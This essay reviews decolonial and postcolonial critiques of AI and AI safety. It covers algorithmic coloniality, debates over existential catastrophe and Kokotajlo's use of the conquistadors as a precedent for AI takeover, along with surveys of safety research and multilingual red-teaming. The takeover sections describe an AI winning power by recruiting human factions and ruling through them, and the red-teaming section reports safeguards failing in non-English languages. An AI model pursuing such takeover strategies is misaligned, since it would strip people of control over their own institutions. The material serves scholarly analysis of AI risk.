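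A research group that wanted to work with these scholars would have to choose between the traditions to some extent. A postcolonial critic might examine how a company's safety framework describes the people it is meant to protect. Someone who follows Mignolo might not accept "existential risk" as the right concept, and might start instead from a body of thought that colonial rulers suppressed. A safety team could use the critic's findings in the next draft of its framework, but how it would use a rejection of its basic concepts is less clear.

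### Three forms of algorithmic coloniality

*Decolonial AI* aims to help researchers use the history of colonialism to anticipate harm. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac wrote it while at DeepMind with Png, who was then at Oxford and whose profile described AI safety's members as unrepresentative. They use the term "algorithmic coloniality" for colonial patterns that continue in how people build and use algorithms, and they describe three forms of it.

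The first is algorithmic oppression, in which automated systems extend one group's unjust dominance over another. Hate-speech detectors, for example, have labelled Black American slang as toxic. This oppression can happen without anyone intending it. In a case from the paper's introduction, an American health care algorithm picked patients for extra medical support by predicting how much their treatment would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs and rejected more of them.

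Algorithmic exploitation occurs when companies or governments take unfair advantage of marginalised people. One example is low-paid data labelling, which companies often send to countries with weak labour laws. Mohamed and colleagues grant that this work also brings income and flexible hours. Another example is testing unfinished systems on people with little legal protection, a form of what research ethicists call "ethics dumping". Mohamed and colleagues say that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tried out its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection was weaker there, and intended to use them later in the United States and Britain.

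The dates support only part of that account. Cambridge Analytica worked on Donald Trump's campaign in 2016, so the Kenyan election in 2017 cannot have been a rehearsal for it, though the Nigerian election could have been. Weak data protection may still explain why the firm did things in Kenya that the law would have forbidden in Britain, but that explanation is about regulation and would apply to any country with weak laws, formerly colonised or not.

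Algorithmic dispossession is the concentration of power, assets or rights in a few hands through rules that others had little part in writing. Mohamed and colleagues cite a review of AI ethics guidelines that found few from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. They also describe the 2019 G20 summit, where three large former colonies, India, Indonesia and South Africa, refused to sign a declaration on international data flows because it did not reflect their priorities. This shows that richer countries had drafted rules that suited themselves. But the refusal is also evidence against the suggestion that former colonies like these have lost the power to act for themselves.

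### What a research team would change

The paper proposes three tactics but does not give an example project for any of them. An invented project makes the differences easier to see. A team in London builds a filter to stop a chatbot from producing hateful text in Nairobi.

In a "critical technical practice", an idea from the computer scientist Philip Agre, the people building a system examine its hidden assumptions as they work. The London team would treat the definition of "hateful" as part of the research. They would record who chose it and check whether the filter blocks harmless remarks in Sheng, the mixture of Swahili, English and other languages that many young people in Nairobi speak. If it did, they would change what they trained the filter to do, instead of mentioning the problem in an impact statement afterwards.

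Mohamed and colleagues apply the same idea to AI safety. Besides checking a system for misalignment, researchers would ask who decided what it should do. The filter might match its specification and still be wrong for people in Nairobi.

"Reverse tutelage" means that people at the centre of power learn from those at its edges. The team would ask people in Nairobi to write the test cases and say which mistakes matter most. It would also publish a model card, a short document that states what a system is for and where it fails, and revise it as users found new faults. In a similar earlier case, users of a tool for scoring toxic language exposed its limitations, and the developers documented improvements in later versions.

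The last tactic is to renew "affective and political communities", which in practice means acting in solidarity with people instead of bestowing technology on them. Much of this part of the paper is about friendship and love, and would be hard to write into a project plan. But Mohamed and colleagues also want people to be able to contest a system and have it reversed. The London team could agree in advance that an elected users' group in Nairobi can have the filter withdrawn. This veto would be a bigger concession for the company than any other measure here, because its managers would give up control as well as collect advice. The team could also support organisations such as the Deep Learning Indaba, which brings together African machine-learning researchers.

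A team could adopt nearly all of this without reading any decolonial theory. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they recommend may not have come from critical theory. One of them, the datasheet that describes what a dataset contains, is modeled on the sheets that come with electronic components. The theory might still make a team more likely to use such methods, or to notice when it is using them only for show, but the paper includes no comparison that would test this.

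### Data colonialism and recent work

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that companies now appropriate human life by turning it into data, much as colonisers appropriated land and labour, and that this recreates a colonising form of power. In their account, both companies and colonisers take something as if it were free and then build an economy on it. Couldry and Mejias don't say the two are equally violent.

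The comparison is weak in one respect. A farmer who loses her land can no longer farm it, but a woman in Accra still has her posts after a company copies them. She may have lost control over them and a share of the profits, which is a real but different complaint. Couldry and Mejias also think companies take data this way from people in rich countries. If a banker in London and a street trader in Lagos are both subjects of data colonialism, the term describes a relation between companies and users, and we learn little from it about what the British Empire did to Nigeria.

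Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, focuses on this inequality between countries in *The New Empire of AI* (2024). She describes the AI industry as a new empire and warns that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The low rates of AI use in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America are consistent with her prediction so far, but it could still turn out to be false. Mobile phones, for example, were also rare in Africa at first and later spread quickly.

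Recent papers have applied these ideas to large language models and similar systems. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) asks AI safety researchers to treat homogenisation, the narrowing of what people write and think, as a threat and test for it. It also asks them to engage with postcolonial studies, Black studies and queer theory. It cites research in which AI writing suggestions pushed people towards Western styles, and warns that methods for increasing diversity could help someone suppress it.

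*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) applies the framework of Mohamed, Png and Isaac to speech recognition. Colonial governments ruled partly through language, and the paper argues that speech recognition that works best in their languages can extend that policy into digital infrastructure. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro use Wynter to predict what safety researchers study. Others have proposed a decolonial form of AI alignment. Most of this work expands the list of AI risks to include harms to languages, cultures and racial groups. It is much harder to find work that uses the theory to study how a system might escape human control.

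### Does "colonial" add anything to "unequal"?

Calling a gap or an unfair relationship "colonial", rather than just "unequal" or "exploitative", adds the claim that colonial rule helped cause it and still shapes it. That claim can be tested if its author says what colonial history should lead us to expect that poverty alone would not.

Data labelling is a good test of how much colonial history explains about AI. Mohamed and colleagues point out that many labellers live in former colonies. But most poor countries are former colonies, so companies seeking low wages would produce the same pattern even if colonial history had no other effect. The paper also cites reports of labelling by prisoners in Finland and low-paid workers in China. That work may be exploitative, but the history of European empires doesn't explain it.

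Other cases fit the colonial explanation better. In 2023 Clément Le Ludec, Maxime Cornet and Antonio Casilli described how French AI companies send labelling work to Madagascar. Many countries have low wages, but Madagascar also has French-speaking workers because France once ruled it. Colonial history therefore helps explain why the work goes there, and describing the relationship only as "unequal" would leave that out.

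Mohamed and colleagues also cite a study by the economists Miriam Bruhn and Francisco Gallego, who compared regions within countries across the Americas. Regions where colonisers had relied heavily on forced labour, for example in mines and on sugar plantations, are poorer today than regions where they had not. Comparing regions of the same country rules out many other explanations, such as differences in national policy. The study is evidence that colonial rule had lasting economic effects that depended on what the colonisers did in each place, but it doesn't show that today's AI companies continue the same practices.

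Comparing Hausa with Amharic could test the argument about speech recognition in a similar way. Hausa is spoken mainly in Nigeria, which Britain ruled, and Niger, which France ruled. Amharic was the language of government in Ethiopia, which Italy occupied for only about five years. If software handled both languages equally badly, after allowing for wealth and the number of speakers, colonial language policy would be a poor explanation. If it handled Amharic much better, the explanation would gain some support, though two languages are far too few to settle the matter.

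Some of the theory can't be tested like this. If coloniality is whatever survives colonialism, a determined reader can find it in any disadvantage that a former colony suffers. Mohamed and colleagues divide the world into "metropoles", or centres of power, and peripheries, but warn that this can reduce real lives to a crude contrast between the West and the rest. China is hard to place in this division. European powers and Japan forced treaties on it and seized parts of its territory, which would put it in the periphery. But the paper also quotes a prediction that poor countries will come to depend on either China or the United States for their AI, which would make China a metropole.

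Calling something "colonial" can also be a moral claim. Suppose a labeller in Kenya earns little because nobody has yet invested in her town. Better pay and more investment would resolve her complaint. But if she is poor because a colonial government took her grandparents' land, whoever gained from it may also owe her family something, even if her pay rises. Someone could accept this argument and still doubt that colonial history helps us predict anything about AI.

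### What decolonisation would require

Many Indigenous scholars think that talk of decolonising a discipline avoids the question of what is owed to Indigenous peoples. In *Decolonization is not a metaphor*, Tuck and Yang (2012) describe hearing speakers at education conferences call on people to "decolonize our schools" without mentioning Indigenous people. They argue that decolonisation in a country such as the United States means returning land to Indigenous nations. They call the looser use of the word one of several "moves to innocence", ways for settlers to relieve their guilt without giving anything up.

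Tuck and Yang argue that colonialism is more than exploitation, because settlers come to stay, take the land and replace its laws with their own. They say socialist states have done this too, citing China's rule in Tibet. They also count immigrants and people of colour among those who live on stolen land. On this view, a company in San Francisco does not decolonise anything by hiring a researcher from Lagos, even if it has good reasons to hire her. Their account does apply to part of the AI industry, since they list extracting minerals for high-tech devices as a form of colonialism.

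Mohamed and colleagues could reply that their paper is about "structural" decolonisation, which concerns language, economics and ways of thinking, and that they separate this from territorial decolonisation. The word "decolonisation" also has a longer history than Tuck and Yang's definition suggests. In Ghana or India it first meant self-government, and the Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o was writing about decolonising the mind in 1986. In 2020, Tapji Garba and Sara-Maria Sorentino objected that Tuck and Yang make slavery secondary to the taking of land. None of these replies removes the practical worry that an AI laboratory could announce a decolonial programme without giving anything up.

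Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, a Nigerian philosopher at Cornell, raises a different objection in *Against Decolonisation* (2022). (He is not the Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò who wrote about elite capture.) He supports decolonisation in its original sense of a colony taking charge of its own politics and economy. He opposes extending it to culture and ideas, which he defines as requiring a former colony to give up everything with the slightest trace of the colonial past. He mainly objects that this denies Africans credit for ideas they chose. In 1871, before British rule was complete, educated people on the Gold Coast set up the Fante Confederation with their own liberal constitution. In the Times Higher Education piece *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, he says that Christian missions, led partly by Africans who had returned from abroad, brought modernity to West Africa, and that colonialism "subverted" it.

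Applied to AI, his argument is a warning against condescension. An engineer in Accra who studies how neural networks work may have compared several approaches and chosen the one she found most convincing. Telling her that her methods are Western treats her as if she absorbed them without thinking.

Reviewers disagreed about the book. *For Modernity* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, recommended it very highly, while Marshall (2022), in *Decolonization and its discontents*, found it lively but flawed. Hull (2023) gives the most detailed reply in *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name*. He accepts much of the history but argues that Táíwò's definition of cultural decolonisation does not fit Kwasi Wiredu of Ghana, the philosopher Táíwò mainly criticises. According to Hull, it does fit Mignolo and the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, whom Táíwò discusses mostly in endnotes. The distinction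 also matters for *Decolonial AI*, which draws on both men.

Wiredu wanted philosophers to compare the ideas that colonial rule had imposed with the ones they had replaced, and keep whichever had better reasons behind them. For instance, he preferred government by consensus, in an updated form of an older African system, to majority rule because he thought everyone had a right to be represented in a decision. He also tried stating philosophical theories in Akan, his first language, to see whether they still made sense. AI researchers could do the same with a term such as "human preferences". If it proved hard to translate, they would have to find out whether Akan lacked a useful concept or the English term had hidden a confusion.

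AI teams could also learn from Táíwò's history of colonial rule. British officials often governed through chiefs picked for obedience, and recorded obsolete or newly invented customs as "tradition". Táíwò calls this "sociocryonics", the freezing of a society. Most people under such rule could not vote, because the chief was supposed to speak for them. A company that wants its chatbot to respect the values of a region of Ghana might ask the chiefs and a few cultural organisations what those values are. The views of the people with most to gain from old hierarchies might then shape millions of conversations. A team that knew how indirect rule worked would also ask young people, women and those who had quarrelled with the chiefs, and would expect the answers to change over time.

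## Colonial history and the meaning of existential catastrophe

Some scholars think colonial history should change what counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom and Ord both define an existential catastrophe by the future that humanity as a whole would lose. The conquest of the Americas does not qualify under their definitions, although it and its aftermath killed most members of many peoples and destroyed their states.

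### Whose world is ending?

People who write popular books about extinction and global catastrophe usually say they want to protect "humanity". Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask whose world these writers expect to end. They conclude that this literature is about "securing white futures" rather than the future in general, and contrast it with futures that Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour have imagined. Their conclusion is a claim about motives, which are hard to establish from a text. A writer may leave out slavery because he cares only about people like himself, or because he is writing about a different subject, such as asteroids.

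They criticised the economist Robin Hanson, among others. His chapter *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, published in 2008, is partly about disasters that leave very few survivors. An industrial society depends on many specialised systems, so losing one, such as electricity, can bring down the others and kill far more people than the original disaster. Hanson assumes that humanity could recover from as few as 100 survivors living close together. They couldn't run an industrial economy and perhaps couldn't even farm, so they might have to start again by hunting and gathering. He writes that it might therefore make sense to "stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers". These people would need the discipline to stay inside until it was safe to come out. They might take turns in the refuge and practise their skills in a protected region between stays.

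Mitchell and Chaudhury wrote that Hanson "quite literally suggests" imprisoning and enslaving people of colour so that whiteness could regenerate. Hanson answered on his blog that he had meant to hire such people and pay them enough to gain their consent. He wrote that if someone planning a long hike suggests bringing an experienced forager as a guide, nobody assumes the plan is to enslave the forager. He also said he didn't much care about the race of the people in the refuge, and asked how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness.

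Hanson is right to reject the accusation, since his chapter does not propose force and the people in the refuge would be the ones who survived. A reader of his blog suggested that Mitchell and Chaudhury had misunderstood the word "disciplined", which in context means self-controlled. They also misreport one of his estimates. Hanson estimates that once survivors were growing as fast as early farmers did, they would regain today's population and productivity within 20,000 years, but Mitchell and Chaudhury present this as the time needed to return to hunting and gathering.

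But the chapter doesn't mention hiring either. Hanson discusses the property rights that might encourage firms to store useful goods for a disaster, but not what the foragers would be paid or whether they could refuse. Quitting is harder for someone in a sealed room deep in a mine than for a hiking guide. A historian of colonialism would also ask who would run the "well protected region". In parts of Australia, officials called Protectors of Aborigines could decide where Aboriginal people lived and worked.

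The plan also has a practical weakness, which follows from Hanson's own economics. He points out that a fence is useful on a prairie but not in a jungle, and foraging skills depend on place in the same way. A hunter from the Kalahari knows its plants and animals, but much of that knowledge would be useless outside a mine in Colorado, especially if the disaster had changed the climate. Mitchell and Chaudhury found a passage in which Hanson hadn't considered that the people in his plan have interests of their own, and they could have said so without accusing him of proposing slavery.

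### Worlds that have already ended

The philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro argue in *The Ends of the World* (2017) that the end of the world began in 1492 for the Indigenous peoples of the Americas. Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, argued in 2018 that much of what other people dread about climate change, such as collapsing ecosystems and forced relocation, has already happened to Indigenous peoples under colonial rule. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, a first-person essay from the climate justice movement, describes the world that others fear losing as "not a world that we have ever had full access to".

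In this sense a world is a people's land, institutions and way of life, and it can end while some of the people live on. The Potawatomi suffered terrible losses, but there are Potawatomi today, and one of them can write about what happened. Human extinction, by contrast, would also prevent all later generations. Hanson notes that if we cared only about the number of deaths, it would hardly matter whether a disaster killed 99 or 99.9 per cent of humanity. With eight billion people alive, those disasters would leave 80 million and 8 million survivors, and either group could have descendants.

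The history of conquest is also poor evidence about how likely human extinction is. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, extinction would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened.

Still, Hanson's reason for treating extinction as special also applies on a smaller scale. If the loss of future generations makes human extinction worse than the deaths alone, the same is true of the destruction of a people, because it ends everything the group might have gone on to do. The loss is smaller than the loss of all humanity, but researchers who reason this way about the species have little excuse for ignoring the destruction of a people.

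Such losses are not always permanent. India and Ghana regained their independence, but many languages have no speakers left, and most Indigenous nations in North America have not recovered most of their land. We can therefore learn more from colonial history about futures in which people survive an AI catastrophe but lose control of their lives than about futures in which everyone dies.

People who have lived through such losses may also use the idea of apocalypse differently from people who fear losing what they have. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, first warns that people who think the end is inevitable may give up, and that those who think they can prevent it may accept the kind of emergency measures that worry Cremer and Kemp. But he argues that apocalyptic politics, like war, is sometimes defensible even though it is always dangerous. It can't be defended when its aims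 are monstrous, as they were for the European colonisers who thought a new world required the genocide of Indigenous peoples. Otherwise, Davidson argues, much depends on who is speaking. Oppressed people can use a vision of the end to understand their position and see new political possibilities, but he doesn't think visions from the powerful do this.

An AI executive who warns of extinction is, in Davidson's terms, speaking from above, while the workers his systems replace would be speaking from below. As with Gebru and Torres's history of transhumanism, the source of a warning doesn't settle whether it is true.

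Some decolonial writers look for better futures in how marginalised people already live. Chipato and Chandler (2023), in *After the end of the world?*, doubt that this can work. They question whether anyone's way of life is really separate from the world that colonial violence made, and they think hopeful visions of the future tend to leave out ongoing violence. They also report Delf Rothe's complaint that white people adopt Indigenous knowledge only as far as it helps them survive. That criticism fits Hanson's refuge much better than the charge of slavery does, although his foragers would survive too.

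Chipato and Chandler call their position the "Black Horizon". They want to end the present world, by which they mean ending a social order built on antiblackness, not causing human extinction, and they decline to design a replacement. Their doubts would apply to an AI company that collected Indigenous visions of the future and changed nothing else. But because they reject attempts to salvage the existing order, they leave AI risk researchers with little to do, even though an AI system could cause a disaster long before anyone had replaced modern society.

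### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

Some AI risk researchers already use colonial history. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, asked what the conquistadors might teach us about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he was responding to an overly simple model of takeover, in which an AI starts in a laboratory with very few resources and so needs a godlike advantage to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

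Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese troops, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of these conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He attributes the rest to diplomatic and strategic skill, which the invaders had gained from earlier conquests.

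Kokotajlo infers that a small force can sometimes take over a large region despite few resources, little local knowledge and infighting, and that its technology and cunning need to be only somewhat better than its opponents'. An AI might therefore take over without miraculous technology, for instance by advising one human faction until it effectively ruled through that faction. He warns that he is not a historian and that his historical cases prove nothing about AI.

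Historians object most to the idea that so few people did the conquering. Matthew Restall includes it among the myths in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). In a 2010 summary of the book's opening chapter, he names the nineteenth-century American historian William Prescott as one of the writers who spread the story of a handful of adventurers. The archaeologist David Carballo points out on Oxford University Press's blog (2021) that this story omits tens of thousands of Mesoamericans who served as warriors, guides and translators. Publishers Weekly's review of Restall's book described the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

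Kokotajlo's own numbers support the historians. For the final assault on Tenochtitlan, he gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the attacking army, and the two sides were roughly equal in size. We therefore have to explain how the Spaniards came to dominate a coalition in which almost everyone else was local, rather than how 500 men defeated an empire of several million.

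After publishing the essay, Kokotajlo wrote down predictions about what a fuller history would show, then checked them against Prescott's book. This was a good way to guard against seeing only what he expected, but the book was old. When a reader in the discussion of *Predictions questions about conquistadors* recommended Restall and other recent historians, Kokotajlo first thought their books might be more slanted than Prescott's, but added that Restall seemed worth reading. By the time of his talk, he was calling military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", which is close to the historians' view.

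In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a reviewer for Times Higher Education complained that Restall sometimes attacked views that few modern readers would admit to holding. Kokotajlo's essay partly supports this complaint, since it mentions the Spaniards' native allies and rejects the legend that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods. Yet it presents the conquest as the work of a small force. Carballo says that people in Mexico have appreciated the native contribution for centuries. An AI researcher who had asked a Mexican historian might have started with the coalition between the Spaniards and their native allies. The historian would not have needed postcolonial theory, because much of the revised account of the conquest came from archives, including documents in Indigenous languages.

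### How much did disease matter?

When AI Impacts posted the essay on the Alignment Forum, one reader objected that Old World diseases were the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and helped start a civil war before Pizarro arrived, and it weakened the Aztec army before the final siege. The reader added that Africans already had immunity to Old World diseases, and that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century even though many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs.

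Kokotajlo added a caveat that such takeovers might be possible only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. He thought disease was less decisive in Mexico because it also killed Cortés's allies, and because Cortés had ruled through the captive emperor for months before smallpox arrived. The second reason is doubtful. Restall argues in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) that Cortés largely invented this period of control and that the emperor went on governing.

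Part of the disagreement was about how population loss affects a state. Kokotajlo reasoned that losing 90 per cent of its people would make an empire about ten times weaker, which matters little if the invaders are outnumbered ten thousand to one. His critic thought the empire would lose its chain of command and stop functioning. In his chapter, Hanson argues that large shocks do disproportionate damage, which supports the critic's view. But most of the population decline in Mexico came in the century after Tenochtitlan fell, so neither account describes the empire Cortés fought.

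Kokotajlo points out that Albuquerque succeeded without the help of plague. But Albuquerque also conquered much less, because he wanted ports and didn't try to rule the empires behind them. The essay's one case without an epidemic is therefore also the least like a complete takeover. Even in the Americas, disease wasn't a wholly separate cause of death. In *The Other Slavery* (2016), the historian Andrés Reséndez argued that enslavement, overwork and hunger had already devastated the Caribbean before the first clear evidence of smallpox there in 1518.

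### From conquest to dispossession

Capturing a capital didn't give the Spaniards control of a country. They knew few of the local languages, so at first they left many native rulers in place and collected tribute through existing systems. The Tlaxcalans, who had been Cortés's most important allies, kept a favoured status. University of Warwick lecture notes quote the historian J. H. Elliott as saying that Spain asserted its sovereignty more effectively in some regions than in others. An independent Inca state survived until 1572, and the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697.

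The reader who recommended Restall concluded that Cortés and Pizarro had not really conquered Mexico and Peru in the way people imagine. Kokotajlo answered that people have been conquered in the sense that matters once their "window of opportunity" to drive the invaders out has closed, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. This definition is useful for AI, but it makes the date of defeat hard to identify at the time; in 1521, for example, a Tlaxcalan noble could reasonably have thought that his side had won.

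Several of Kokotajlo's inferences still hold. An AI wouldn't need to be stronger than everyone else combined if it could recruit some of them, and the historians' evidence makes that more plausible. Quarrels among the conquerors didn't protect the people they conquered, even though Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him. A later essay, *Cortes AI Risk and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, considers AI systems that expect to grow weaker relative to their rivals, which could give them a reason to act early. Its author acknowledges that this assumes alignment has failed and several AI systems are competing.

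If the armies at Tenochtitlan were of similar size, the battle shows that slightly better technology and cunning can help a small group win a fairly even fight and then take over the winning side, not that they can overcome odds of thousands to one. Researchers who accept this would spend less time asking how powerful an AI must be to defeat humanity and more time asking who might want its help. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join an enemy of the Aztecs, and a government losing a war could have equally good reasons to hand military decisions to an AI system it did not fully understand.

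The history also changes which institutions look vulnerable. The reader who recommended Restall noted that the Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, who were already divided among many small states and had no single emperor to capture. Similarly, an AI system might gain more from controlling one central authority than one of many independent ones. But the Aztecs' enemies were divided too, and that gave Cortés his allies, so dividing power helps only if the separate parts don't ally with the invader.

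Kokotajlo's cases cover little of what happens to the losers, a gap that colonial scholars can help fill. Spaniards in Mexico and Peru wanted tribute and labour, so they needed the local population alive. Patrick Wolfe, a historian of settler colonialism, argued in 2006 that settlers elsewhere mainly wanted land and so had a reason to remove the people living on it. If Wolfe is right, the fate of a defeated people depends partly on whether the victors need its work. Mexico could therefore be too optimistic a precedent for AI. An AI system that relied on human workers would have a reason to keep them alive, but that reason would disappear once machines could do the work.

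### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a risk of sudden catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system escaping control and killing or permanently disempowering everyone. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms. In her example, AI increases manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, distrust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each problem makes the others harder to fix, and society slowly loses its ability to absorb shocks, until a crisis it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

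Kasirzadeh's distinction is compatible with the usual definition of existential catastrophe, which covers an irreversible collapse whether it takes an afternoon or fifty years. Researchers can therefore use it to study gradual loss without first agreeing with Danowski and Viveiros de Castro about what a world is. People who study surveillance or labour can also use it to connect their work to existential risk, as long as they can show how the harms they study contribute to a collapse.

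That condition matters because almost any social problem could be one small part of an accumulation. A biased hiring system harms the people it rejects, but unfairness alone doesn't make it an existential risk. A researcher would have to show that such systems weaken something society needs to recover, such as courts that can overturn a decision, and that the damage gets harder to reverse as it grows.

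The conquest of Mexico involved both sudden and gradual catastrophe. The siege of 1521 was sudden and devastating for the people of Tenochtitlan, while the Tlaxcalans lost power to the Spaniards over generations. By Kokotajlo's account, Spain broke treaties it had signed with its allies. The Tlaxcalan case doesn't fit Kasirzadeh's model exactly, because the Tlaxcalans lost much of their independence without the final collapse she describes. People could lose control to AI systems in the same way, with their cities intact and their own officials still in office. To detect that, researchers would have to track each year which decisions people could still reverse.

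## What technical safety research studies now, and what would be added

AI safety researchers publish very little about catastrophe, sudden or gradual, at the main academic conferences. *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, uses Sylvia Wynter's ideas to predict what the field studies. Among the 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, Silva and Oduro found 2,182 that were mainly about AI safety. Only 28 of those dealt mainly with scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it has bad aims).

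They found even less about race. Eight safety papers mentioned it, and none named Black communities. Critics therefore seem right that something is missing, but the count makes it harder to argue that the founders' fear of extinction determines what most researchers work on.

### What the count measured

Silva and Oduro had language models read each paper's title and abstract. A cheap model first sorted the papers into AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It kept unclear cases as safety or ethics, because a more careful second pass could discard papers but not recover any the first had missed. This left the 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses)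 and alignment training (adjusting a model's behaviour to fit what its makers want) made up 72 per cent of the safety papers.

About 11 per cent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. That gap comes partly from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harm to people and groups, so most ethics abstracts were bound to mention it. They also told the model that catastrophic risk alone did not count as harm to people, so an abstract about stopping terrorists from using AI to start a pandemic could count as not mentioning such harm.

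The figures on race have a similar problem. The sorting rules assign a paper on social bias in language models to ethics unless it treats bias mainly as a safety problem in advanced models, which removes many of the papers most likely to mention race from the safety count. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer other measures, the most useful of which covers 254 papers, from either class, in which race was a substantial topic. The model classified each abstract by whether it described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, ethics, both or neither, and only three abstracts used any safety vocabulary. This is better evidence that the two literatures are separate, although the ordinary words for this kind of harm, "bias" and "discrimination", both count as ethics vocabulary. Ethics researchers don't often name Black communities either. They did so in 77 papers, or 1.8 per cent of the ethics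 total.

The count of 28 papers on catastrophic dangers probably understates the whole field's work on them. Silva and Oduro counted each paper under one main topic, so a study that looked inside a model for signs of deception would usually count as interpretability. They also left out workshops, journals, company reports, forum posts and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where tests of dangerous capabilities might well appear. Much of the work that worries critics appears in these excluded sources.

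In 98 per cent of cases, a second language model from a different family made the same decision about whether to keep a paper. The two models agreed less on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper's aims. One of the researchers checked 131 disagreements by hand and agreed with the original label in 96. The definition of safety is a bigger source of uncertainty. Of 1,882 papers that the earlier co-authorship study had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's method classed only 27 per cent as safety and most of the others as reliability or general machine learning.

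The study also has no data on who wrote the papers, so it cannot show that the field's makeup caused the gap. Researchers who study race may prefer ethics conferences, which published 55 per cent of the race-focused papers but only 2.5 per cent of all papers. Reviewers at the other conferences may favour results that a computer can score. To test the critics' preferred explanation, the field's makeup, researchers would have to link topics to authors, for example by checking whether safety papers from African universities mention harm to people more often than similar papers from California.

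### A broader field under a broader definition

Before proposing "critical bridging" between safety and ethics, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reached a more generous view of the field in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They searched two academic databases for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in their titles, abstracts or keywords, and added papers connected to 11 influential works. After reading the results and discarding most of them, they had 383 papers.

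Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system works on clean data but fails on messy data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included machines that resist correction or tamper with their reward signal, and a few papers on existential risk itself. The two researchers concluded that AI safety continues a long engineering tradition, like aviation safety. They think equating it with existential risk drives away potential contributors and makes people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general.

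Their search terms included "robust", which helped produce this result by favouring papers on robustness. They also acknowledge excluding LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and they closed the search on 1 November 2023. About 85 per cent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count appeared in 2024 and 2025, so the review covers the field before most of its recent growth.

Still, both studies found that existential risk takes up little of the peer-reviewed literature, and their findings on method are also similar. Words about people, health and society formed the largest cluster in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's abstracts, but they mostly described why the researchers had done the work, which was usually to design and test an algorithm. Including every paper on blurred photographs makes the field broader than one devoted to superintelligence, but no closer to history or anthropology.

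### Testing models in more languages

Red-teaming in languages other than English has the most supporting results of the proposed additions. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), which covers Singlish, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, notes that earlier work concentrated on English. A model can process a request in another language well enough to answer it, yet fail to refuse when it should.

XSafety, an early benchmark, showed this problem in widely used models across ten languages. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a simple change to the prompt could reduce ChatGPT's unsafe answers to non-English questions by 42 per cent. At least part of the problem was therefore easy to fix once researchers had looked for it.

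In late 2024, a Singapore government agency and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a challenge across nine countries in which participants tried to get chatbots to give culturally biased answers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes it as the first multilingual and multicultural safety exercise focused on the Asia-Pacific. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that participants broke through the safeguards more often in regional languages than in English. The number of successful attacks depends partly on how many people tried in each language, so a test that puts the same requests in every language is better evidence of whether safeguards are weaker in some languages.

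In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report a Singapore-led test of two openly available models by government safety institutes and similar offices from eight countries and the European Union. The institutes gave both models the same kinds of harmful and harmless requests in ten languages, and produced more than 6,000 new translations to do so. Human annotators judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results were generally a little worse in other languages than in English, by 10 to 15 per cent at most.

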